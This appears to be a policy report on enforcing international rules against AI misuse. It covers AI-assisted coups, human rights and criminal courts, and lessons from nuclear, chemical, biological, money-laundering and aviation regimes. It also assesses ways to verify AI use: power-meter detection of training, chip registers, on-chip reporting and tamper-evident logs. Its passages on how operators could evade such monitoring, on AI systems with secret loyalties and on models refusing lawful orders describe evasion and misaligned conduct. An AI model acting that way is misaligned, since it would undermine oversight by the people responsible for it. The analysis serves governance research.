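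- **Exclusive access.** A small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan, develop weapons or break into computer systems before anyone else could respond.

The plotters could be politicians, generals or company executives, so the argument supports both sides of the Pentagon dispute. It gives Anthropic a reason to worry about surveillance and the government a reason to worry about a private company deciding how military software behaves.

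Today's AI is far from replacing an army. A coup needs people to hold buildings and arrest rivals, and software cannot do that without large numbers of capable robots. This is a convincing objection to the idea that AI could carry out a sudden military coup in the next few years. It is weaker against the idea that a leader already in office could use AI to gradually remove the checks on his power, because he can keep his existing police and use AI mainly to watch everyone else.

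Another objection is that opponents will have AI too. Courts, journalists and rival politicians could use it to uncover a plot, and other countries could help them. Whether this works depends on how widely people share the best models. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want more than one group to have access to the most powerful systems. But wider access also gives criminals more chances, so a measure against coups could make criminal misuse worse.

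Their other proposals include independent audits for secret loyalties and AI systems that refuse to help with a coup. Such refusals would make the systems less obedient, so military commanders may not want to buy them. The appeals court counted trained refusals as a supply chain risk, and a general might reasonably fear that a model would mistake a lawful order for an unlawful one during a crisis. A law requiring every supplier to build in the same refusal would remove some of the commercial pressure, but the government would have to accept a limit on itself.

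The argument relies on history and on scenarios about future AI, and no one has yet carried out a coup in the way it describes. It still casts doubt on the assumption that making AI obedient leaves politics unchanged. Most of the safeguards Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose are national. International bodies usually respond to a coup after it succeeds, for example by suspending the country's membership. ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, and their military governments left the bloc in January 2025.

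### What human rights courts can do

Courts are the main international check on a government that has already misused AI against its own people. Individuals can bring complaints against any Council of Europe member state to the European Court of Human Rights, usually after trying the national courts. The court can rule on surveillance even when a government claims to be protecting national security.

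Victims of secret surveillance often cannot prove that it happened. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a complaint from a man who could not show that anyone had intercepted his calls. Russian law allowed such broad interception, and offered such poor remedies, that the law's existence was enough to support his complaint. The court has since ruled on AI as well, finding in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) that Russia violated a peaceful protester's rights when police used facial recognition to identify him and arrest him in the Moscow metro.

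The European Court of Human Rights works slowly and does not always forbid mass surveillance. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), it found that Britain's bulk interception of messages lacked proper safeguards, such as independent authorisation, but accepted that governments may use bulk interception if the safeguards are good enough. The first complaints dated from 2013, and Britain had replaced the law by the time of the judgment.

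The Strasbourg court also relies on governments to carry out its judgments. Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights before the Glukhin ruling and has ignored the court since. A democratic government that lost the surveillance case would probably change its law, but one using AI to eliminate its opposition might leave the convention instead.

The EU's 27 member states are also subject to its Court of Justice, which ruled in 2020 that a government cannot order telecoms companies to hand over everyone's communications data indiscriminately, even for national security. Privacy law can therefore limit the data an agency's model receives, even if the AI Act does not cover the model.

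About 20 states in the Americas accept the authority of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. In 2023 the court found that Colombia had violated the rights of a group of human rights lawyers by spying on them for years. The United States does not accept that court's authority, and no regional human rights court covers China. People in both countries therefore depend on national courts, which in China are not independent of the Communist Party.

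### What criminal courts can do

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals, including presidents. It can prosecute genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, generally if they took place in a member state or a member's citizen committed them. More than 120 states have joined, but the United States, China, Russia and India have not. The Security Council can refer crimes in non-member states to the ICC, but any permanent member can veto a referral.

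Reading citizens' messages is not an ICC crime. It could become evidence of one if a government used the results to imprison or kill its opponents as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. An official who ordered the searches might then be guilty of aiding persecution, a crime against humanity. The AI model's records could show who gave the order, if the government had kept them and a later government handed them over. Seizing power is not an ICC crime either, though a new regime's violence might be.

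The ICC has no police, so it relies on governments to make arrests. The Philippines arrested its former president Rodrigo Duterte on an ICC warrant in March 2025, after he had lost power and fallen out with his successor. Vladimir Putin was still in office and wanted by the ICC when he visited Mongolia in September 2024, and Mongolia, an ICC member, did not arrest him.

The ICC could take up the weapons case only after a biological weapon had been used. An amendment to the court's founding treaty makes using biological weapons a war crime, for states that have accepted the amendment. Developing them breaches the treaty on biological weapons but is not in itself a crime that the ICC can try.

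## What made other international technology rules enforceable?

International courts rely on governments to carry out their rulings, and a government that misuses AI will rarely punish itself. Other technologies pose the same problem, yet some international rules about them have worked for decades. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine have them. Airlines from almost every country follow the same safety standards. Other rules failed badly, and comparing them with the successful ones helps predict which AI rules governments could enforce.

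### What 224 studies of treaties found

The broadest evidence comes from public health researchers who used meta-analysis, the statistical method medicine uses to combine the results of many trials. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries. Only 82 gave enough detail to be combined, leaving data on 53 treaties. Because the studies measured very different outcomes, from child labour to migration, the researchers converted each result to a common statistical scale.

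Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what their drafters wanted. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no significant effect in the intended direction. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results and was associated with more child labour.

A likely reason for the difference is reciprocity, which *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* describes in a comparison of treaty regimes. If one country raises a forbidden tariff, its trading partners lose money and can bring a claim against it. No other government suffers a comparable loss when a government mistreats its own citizens, as in the surveillance case.

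Outside trade and finance, an enforcement mechanism was the only feature drafters can choose that seemed to help treaties succeed. Mathieu Poirier, who worked on the study, defines this in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* as the possibility of a specific penalty from a court, committee or other legal authority. Examples include fines and expulsion from a treaty body. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with success.

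This is a bad sign for the Council of Europe's AI convention, which relies on national oversight bodies and reports and has almost nothing that fits Poirier's definition. Treaties negotiated through human rights organisations and UN agencies also had no measurable effect on average, while those negotiated through economic bodies had one. Treaties negotiated by smaller groups seemed to do better, perhaps because each additional country weakens the text.

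However, the title of the 2022 paper overstates the evidence, because governments choose which treaties to join. A children's rights treaty can look effective because governments that already protect children join it with little change in policy, or harmful because repressive governments join for the diplomatic credit. Researchers can adjust for a country's wealth but not easily for its government's intentions. The finding on enforcement has the same weakness, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already plan to obey.

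Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may look ineffective only because nobody has studied them rigorously. They found that measured effects were larger at signature than after ratification, and suggest that the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave. If so, the AI convention may already have done some good, even with only one ratification. But governments may also sign treaties just as they are changing their behavior for other reasons.

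Averages across treaties are least informative about rare disasters, because researchers cannot count the biological weapons that a treaty prevented in the way they can count working children. The history of individual regimes is more useful for studying such disasters.

### Nuclear material and the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries use nuclear material for peaceful purposes. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires all its members except the five recognised nuclear powers to accept the agency's inspections.

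The inspectors' basic method is bookkeeping. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where it keeps them. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the records, and leave cameras and seals that reveal whether anyone has moved it between visits. The method works because a bomb needs a fairly predictable amount of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, both of which are hard to make.

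The International Atomic Energy Agency's yardstick for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235 per weapon. Before June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. It contained roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

When inspectors find a breach, the agency's statute sets out what happens next. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes the steps:

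1. The inspectors "shall report" the breach to the agency's director-general.
2. The director-general must report it to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries.
3. If the board agrees that there is a breach, it must report the country to all the agency's members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

This procedure requires a vote by the board, so it is not fully automatic. By 2022 it had led to six findings of non-compliance, according to VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna.

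Iran has been through the procedure twice, with very different results. The board reported Iran in 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared nuclear activities. The Security Council ordered Iran to stop certain work and then imposed several rounds of sanctions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China voted for those sanctions.

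On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach, this time because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the board did not refer the matter to the Council until 9 September 2026, when it voted 23 to 3 to do so, with Russia and China against.

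Both countries can veto new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). In November the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The inspectors had detected Iran's non-compliance in both cases, but the permanent members of the Security Council agreed on a penalty only in 2006.

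Detection has failed too. Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites but missed a large secret programme elsewhere. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that the agency's discoveries in Iraq and Iran depended partly on intelligence services and whistleblowers. A country can also leave the NPT. In 1992 inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

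### Chemical weapons and an unused inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is among the most successful disarmament treaties. It bans an entire class of weapons and has its own inspectors at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared, and OPCW inspectors verified the destruction.

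The convention also covers weapons that a country hasn't declared. Any member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site on the other's territory. The accused country may get as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, and it has no right to refuse them. It can protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers abusive, but only if three-quarters of its members agree within 12 hours.

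No country is known to have ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal how it learned about the site, and the accused country could respond with a challenge of its own. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused country would look innocent even if it had moved the weapons the day before. The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

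Syria is the Chemical Weapons Convention's hardest case. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some of its chemical weapons capability. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigation that had been identifying who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. Members of the OPCW, the body that implements the convention, then voted 82 to 24 to let it assign blame itself. In April 2020 its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in March 2017.

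The OPCW's members thus made it possible, by majority vote, to assign blame for chemical attacks without the Security Council. But they could add only a small penalty. In April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights in the organisation, and Bashar al-Assad's government stayed in power until rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

### Biological weapons and a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors and only a tiny support staff. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council.

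The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s it was also setting up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug maker but secretly worked on weapons. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

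Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme but could not prove it, and the Soviet Union would have vetoed a complaint to the Security Council. They learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, after it had run for most of two decades despite the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned it completely.

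Governments spent more than six years negotiating a system of inspections for the treaty. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats. The second objection is hard to dismiss, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same fermenters, and a small sample of a pathogen can be regrown after the inspectors leave. But rejecting the draft gave up even a modest chance of detecting another program like Biopreparat.

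The ban covers the weapons case because lawyers generally read such treaties as applying regardless of the technology used, as *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes.

### Money laundering and a list that banks read

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It publishes standards, such as a requirement that banks know who their customers are, and teams of officials from other countries review how well each government applies them. More than 200 jurisdictions have agreed to follow the standards, although FATF has neither a treaty nor inspectors with legal powers.

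Three times a year, FATF publishes a "grey list" of countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses, and a "black list" of countries that other governments should treat as high-risk. A bank that does business with a listed country may face extra checks, costs and questions from its own regulator. Many banks therefore become more cautious or leave, even without a government order. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

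Pakistan was on the grey list from June 2018 to October 2022. To get off it, the government had to complete 34 actions, including passing new laws and prosecuting people who financed terrorism. In February 2020, days before a FATF meeting, a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed, whom India and the United States accuse of planning the 2008 Mumbai attacks. He had been in and out of detention for years. Pakistan may have done some of this for show, but it did more than it had in response to years of foreign requests.

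The method has drawbacks. Cautious banks have also dropped charities and people who send money home to poor countries, and some governments have used FATF's standards as an excuse to restrict campaign groups. FATF is also more lenient with powerful countries when it draws up its lists. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States the lowest possible grade for transparency about who owns companies, but FATF has never put the country on the grey list.

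### Aviation audits and closed airspace

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency that grew out of a 1944 conference in Chicago. The American and British delegations disagreed bitterly about who should control routes and fares, and governments settled most of those questions later, country by country. But the delegates did agree on technical rules for things like pilot licences and air traffic control, and national regulators still enforce those rules.

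Under the Chicago Convention, a country must recognise another's pilot licences and aircraft certificates, but only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. Since 1999, ICAO has audited how governments supervise their airlines, and it publishes serious failures. Other countries can then turn away that government's airlines.

In January 2015 ICAO's auditors found that Thailand was not properly checking whether its airlines were fit to fly. Japan and South Korea soon blocked new charter flights by Thai airlines, and in December the United States barred Thai airlines from starting new services there. Thailand, which relies heavily on tourism, created a new aviation regulator and made its international airlines reapply for their certificates. ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017. The auditors had no power to ground aircraft, but other countries could restrict Thai airlines' flights at little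 cost to themselves.

### Four conditions, and whether AI meets them

The successful rules had some or all of four features: an input that violators could not easily get elsewhere, breaches that outsiders could see, agreement among the strongest states, and a penalty that others could apply with little loss to themselves. For finance and aviation, the input is access to the world's banks and foreign airports, which a country cannot replace by building its own.

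| | Scarce input | Visible breaches | Shared interest among the strongest states | Cheap penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes: enriched uranium and plutonium | Often | Yes in 2006, no in 2026 | No |
| Chemical weapons | Partly: some ingredients | Use yes, production less so | Partly | Partly: loss of votes |
| Biological weapons | No | Rarely | On paper | No |
| Money laundering | Yes: access to major banks | Partly: through reviews | Mostly | Yes |
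| Aviation safety | Yes: access to foreign airports | Yes: through audits | Yes | Yes |
| **Training frontier AI** | Yes: advanced chips | Partly | Not yet | Partly: withholding chips |
| **Using AI through a company** | Partly: access to the best models | To the company | Against criminals | Yes: closing accounts |
| **Using AI on one's own computers** | No, once the user has the model | No | Against criminals | No |

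Training a frontier model comes closest to the nuclear case. It takes many thousands of advanced chips, and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures most of them. A very large data centre is also hard to hide because it uses so much electricity, but an outsider cannot tell from the building what the chips are doing. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so governments already know how to withhold this input. Such restrictions would not work against the United States itself. They also reduce American companies' sales and encourage smuggling, and China is developing its own chips.

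Enforceable rules on AI training would need a shared interest among the major powers, which is missing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss why early nuclear controls failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve America's lead and rejected it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible two decades later, when both superpowers could destroy each other and wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. In one of the reviewed works, Boudreaux and colleagues consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. By the same logic, China would probably see any treaty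 that freezes America's lead in AI as unfair.

Using a model is much harder to control than training one. Training is expensive, but a copy of the finished model costs almost nothing and runs on far fewer chips than training requires. In the criminal case, two of the conditions, visible breaches and a penalty that is easy to impose, hold only while the gang uses a hosted model.

FATF and ICAO suggest another approach to criminal misuse of AI. They judge whether each government supervises its own banks or airlines, rather than trying to catch individual launderers or careless pilots, and other countries respond if a government doesn't. Governments could similarly judge whether a country makes the companies that host powerful models identify their customers and report attacks. If it didn't, other countries could keep those companies out of their markets, as the EU can already do under its AI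 Act.

This might work against a small country that sheltered careless companies. It would be much less effective against the United States, home to most of the leading developers, because many countries would lose more than the United States would if they shut out its models. FATF's leniency towards the United States suggests that AI rules would probably be enforced leniently against it too.

None of the four conditions clearly holds for the surveillance and weapons cases. A government that runs a model on its own computers needs no continuing supply and reveals little to outsiders. The strongest states are also among the most likely to use AI for these purposes.

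### Is nuclear control the right comparison?

The IAEA is the most popular model for an international AI body, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks the nuclear and chemical treaties as the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. According to Hatz, they also object that software is hard to detect, private companies do most of the research, experts disagree about the danger, and the technology changes quickly.

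The most damaging objection is that inspectors would have no reliable measure of AI capabilities. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, and they know from physics how much is enough for a bomb. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent, so an "IAEA for AI" could copy the agency's form "without its epistemic foundation". Inspectors could count chips, but chips are a poor guide to misuse because the same ones can help a doctor read scans or a secret police force read letters, and developers keep finding ways to get more from each chip.

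*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* defends the comparison by pointing out that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and grew into today's intrusive inspections. A weak AI agency might grow in the same way. The paper also predicted that the AI summits and Yoshua Bengio's scientific reports would help governments agree about the risks. The summits have since turned away from risk, which makes that part of the defence look weaker than it did in 2025.

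Hatz defends the comparison more modestly. It can be useful even when the technologies differ, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Nuclear history also makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, since powerful governments once seriously considered giving up control of the bomb. These are good reasons to study the IAEA, but they do little to show that an AI version would work.

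Some people favor aviation and finance as models for governing AI. Like AI, both are huge private industries that people use every day, and their companies gain from common rules because they want to sell across borders. In aviation, ICAO's rules also keep accident investigations separate from decisions about blame, so pilots and airlines have less reason to hide what went wrong. AI companies might admit more failures under similar rules.

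The case for using finance as a model rests partly on speed. A commentary in IPS Journal by a former chief of staff at the OECD cites FATF as proof that governments can create a body quickly when they concentrate on the problem. It also praises the OECD's convention against bribery, under which members approve reviews of each country by "consensus minus one", so no single government can block a report. This would improve on the consensus rule in the talks on autonomous weapons. But the commentary acknowledges that AI has no counterpart to the Basel Committee, where bank supervisors with similar jobs and powers meet, because few countries have an AI ministry and those ministries cannot investigate companies.

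Financial rules are also easier to enforce because large sums of money usually have to pass through a bank, and governments can require the bank to check them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that someone who runs AI on their own computers goes through no such intermediary. The same approach therefore suits hosted AI models but works poorly for models that people run privately.

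*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* raises a different objection to these models. ICAO, FATF and the International Maritime Organization have no treaty behind them to stop a dangerous technology from spreading, whereas the IAEA has the NPT. Aviation safety also deals mostly with accidents and carelessness. Every government wants its planes to land safely and so benefits when an auditor finds a fault, but a government that uses AI to find its critics wants to hide this from auditors.

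Aviation offers one close parallel to deliberate misuse by a state. In May 2021 Belarus used a false bomb threat to make a Ryanair flight from Athens to Vilnius land in Minsk, where police arrested Roman Protasevich, an opposition journalist on board. The EU closed its airspace to Belarusian airlines within two weeks. ICAO's council did not condemn Belarus until July 2022, after an investigation.

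The aviation rules thus led to both a finding and a penalty against the government of Belarus, although it still imprisoned Protasevich. But the breach was easy to see, because Belarus had diverted a European airliner carrying more than 100 other people. If it had instead used an AI model to find Protasevich's sources in Minsk by reading their messages, foreign governments might never have known, or might have had only a rumour to justify closing their airspace.

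## Could inspectors check how an AI model is used?

A government's misuse of an AI model is much harder to see than its diversion of an airliner, so a rule against such misuse would need verification, meaning that an outside party checks whether governments are following the rule. Researchers are getting better at checking whether a data centre is training an AI model, but checking what people do with a finished model is much harder, partly because misuse can take so little computing.

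### How much computing does misuse take?

Computing work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. As of September 2025, the largest training run for which the research group Epoch AI had published an estimate took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Running a finished model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. A token is a piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word on average, and the active parameters are those the model uses to process it. Suppose someone has a model with 100 billion active parameters process 100 million tokens, the equivalent of 750 long novels:

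2 × 100 billion parameters × 100 million tokens = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The training run takes 25 million times as much computation as the smaller job. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of that speed would take nearly five months to complete the training run. One server with eight H100s, running at only 10% of that speed, would finish the smaller job in about seven hours.

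A body that monitored large computing sites could detect the training run from the building, the chip purchases and the electricity use, but it would probably miss the server. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) calls clusters of about the server's size "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

The comparison assumes that the user already has a copy of the model and a server with enough memory to run it. The formula also leaves out some of the extra computing that very long texts require. A hacking campaign might need many more tokens, because an AI agent can make many failed attempts, but a campaign a thousand times larger would still take 25,000 times less computing than the training run. Inspectors could find the large sites that a company needs to serve millions of customers, but a gang's requests would be a tiny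 part of the computing done there.

Even mass surveillance might need only a modest computer room. If a government had the same model read 50 messages a day from each of 10 million people, at 20 tokens a message, it would use 2 × 10²¹ FLOP a day, which about 30 of the eight-chip servers could supply. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cover only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They chose this limit partly to avoid intruding on smaller users, and they acknowledge that AI run on a smaller scale may also be dangerous.

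Other work also concentrates on training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training as a substitute for rules on dangerous development and deployment, because such rules are hard to specify while AI safety is so poorly understood. The UN Scientific Advisory Board has published a brief on verification which, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, defines the task as confirming things like how a model was trained, what it can do and whether its safety tests were done properly. A developer could prove all three before any customer used the model.

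Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think the use of models is generally harder to regulate than their development, for four reasons:

- People use models in so many settings that the same request can be lawful from a security tester and criminal from a hacker.
- Checking use exposes more private and security-sensitive information.
- A small amount of use might be enough to create a biological or cyber weapon, so inspectors would have to examine a large share of all use.
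- Most ways of proving that a model ran as claimed are many times slower than running it.

### What each method would reveal

| Method | What it would show about use | Readiness | Cost in privacy and trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting declared data centres | Whether chips are training a model or running one | Early tests | Low for power meters, higher for visits |
| Chip registers | Nothing, only who owns the chips | Proposal | Low, though they reveal a country's capacity |
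| On-chip reporting | Which model ran | Some features exist | High if the chip has hidden functions |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who rented chips and for how long | Companies hold billing records; a global duty is a proposal | Customers lose anonymity |
| Tamper-evident logs | Requests and answers | Design | Very high if anyone can read them |
| Whistleblowers | What the user was trying to do | Ready | Low if reports are narrow and confidential |

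A government would declare its large data centres and state what each one does. Inspectors would visit, count the chips and install sensors that the operator could not alter, then compare the readings with the declaration.

A power meter can reveal training because the chips work in step. They calculate, exchange results and start again, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a site whose operator claimed to be running only finished models. When the operator did nothing to hide training, their method caught at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of the eight ways of hiding they then tried, only drastically varying the amount of work in each step succeeded. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still exposed at least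 87% of those runs. In small-scale training, this method also required 93% to 267% more computing to get an equally good model.

This is encouraging evidence that inspectors could catch secret training at a known site, though the power data were simulated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cautions that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Tests on real hardware are at an early stage. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) both use measurements from an Nvidia H200, a newer chip than the H100. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines only how much computation took place. None of these measurements would show an inspector whether a model was being used for a harmless task or to plan a break-in.

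**Chip registers and on-chip reporting.** A register would record the owner of every advanced AI chip, so inspectors could notice if a country had bought more chips than it declared. A treaty could also require chips to record which model they ran, or to run only approved models. This could build on confidential computing, a feature of some recent Nvidia chips that keeps data secret during processing and can prove which code ran. Scher compares the approved-models requirement to the digital locks on films and software, which have a poor record.

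Harack and colleagues expect that new on-chip features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. Designing them might require help from Nvidia and its Chinese competitor Huawei. Rival governments would also worry about hidden functions, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

**Identity checks on cloud customers.** People without enough chips can rent them from cloud companies, which could check customers' identities as banks do. Under one proposal in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, these companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and give a warning as the total approached a legal threshold. They would not need to look at the customer's data or code. But the seven-hour job in the example takes about 56 chip-hours, while the training run takes nearly 350 million. A threshold low enough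 to catch the seven-hour job would also catch many harmless customers.

Users' names still help police after an attack and provide context for requests beforehand. A request to find flaws in a hospital's software is less worrying if it comes from the hospital's own security contractor.

**Tamper-evident logs.** A log of requests and answers would show use directly, provided that the operator could not secretly change it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device for this. The checks would work as follows:

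1. The device sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and computes a hash of the data that passes through. A hash is a short string that works like a fingerprint. Any change to the data changes the hash, but the hash does not reveal the data.
2. The inspector receives the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random and asks for the matching data.
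4. The operator sends the data to a secure facility. Software there compares it with the hashes, reruns the model to confirm its answers and checks whether the use broke a rule. The inspector sees only the result.

Tiny rounding differences can make a model's answers vary, so a dishonest operator might blame chance when an inspector reruns the model and gets a different answer. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that an inspector who knows the key settings can reproduce an answer exactly.

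Cankaya and colleagues estimate that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The operator would also have to store the data for as long as the agreement required. The device would not determine whether a use was allowed, and it could not find undeclared sites.

Random checks are good at catching an operator who falsifies many records. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. But misuse can be much rarer. If a gang sends 1,000 of the billion requests that a company receives, the same number of checks has only about a 0.3% chance of finding any of them. To catch the gang reliably, software would have to examine almost every request.

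**Whistleblowers.** An employee can reveal what the user was trying to do, which the other methods mostly miss. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could add a secure way to report and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

Governments could set up whistleblower programs without new technology, but whether they work depends on how many people know about the misuse and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers would reliably expose small-scale use, because it needs few people. Obedient AI could make the problem worse by replacing employees who might have spoken out.

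Harack and colleagues judge that nobody can verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around chip-based and sensor-based verification methods until there is much more research and testing. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that developers can work under limits that outsiders verify and audit. That is plausible for developers, but outsiders may still be unable to verify what each customer does.

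### Who gets to read the logs?

A log that could expose the gang would also contain a patient's symptoms, a company's product plans and a journalist's notes. If an international inspector could read it, any government that controlled or infiltrated the inspectorate might read it too. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that overly broad monitoring could become surveillance of legitimate users. Scher warns that governments could use verification tools for political repression.

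Automatic filters would reduce the number of requests people had to read, but not by enough. If a filter wrongly flagged just 0.1% of a billion requests, someone would have to sort through a million innocent ones to find the gang's 1,000. Some misuse also looks innocent. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) points out that a request for surveillance software can look like ordinary programming or data analysis, so a filter trained on openly harmful language may miss it. Inspectors could look at more of the user's history to understand the purpose, but the user would lose more privacy.

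Checks on training are much less intrusive, because a power meter does not read anyone's messages.

Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that inspectors can check private data without seeing it. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have shown how this could work. Each side can inspect the code before it runs on data from more than one organisation, and the code reveals only the result. Harack thinks companies and regulators could already use this approach at scale for commercial models, but he does not trust today's confidential computing to withstand a determined attack by a country such as the United States or China. For state secrets, he proposes a neutral data centre that rival countries would oversee together.

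This addresses companies' worries about trade secrets well, but users' worries about privacy less well, because a result that helps police stop a gang has to identify an account. The people who write the check also decide what counts as misuse, and China's rules on what models must refuse show how political that decision can be. Harack notes that inspectors may need to keep parts of their tests secret, since a test for biological weapons knowledge could contain such knowledge, and a company that knew the questions could prepare for them. But that secrecy would make it hard for the public to tell whether inspectors were also searching for dissidents.

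International inspectors could avoid much of this conflict by checking whether the company ran the agreed misuse filter on every request. They would need only a yes or no answer. The company would pass suspicious cases to national police, who could need a court order to see more. Even this check would be difficult. Scher thinks companies could fairly easily add new kinds of misuse to their existing filters, but would find it hard to prove to outsiders that the filters covered everything.

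### Open weights and private hardware

Every method needs either something to inspect, such as a known site, registered chip, customer record or log, or an insider willing to talk. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own server may provide none of these. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so a treaty might have to cover gaming computers or limit the AI they can run. They also think governments will find it nearly impossible to control how people retrain a model once its weights have spread widely.

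The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes how developers can put a hidden watermark in a model's weights. This might help investigators identify the model after an attack, but it would not alert anyone beforehand. Keeping the weights private does not guarantee that the model won't be misused either, since a state might steal them. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for verification.

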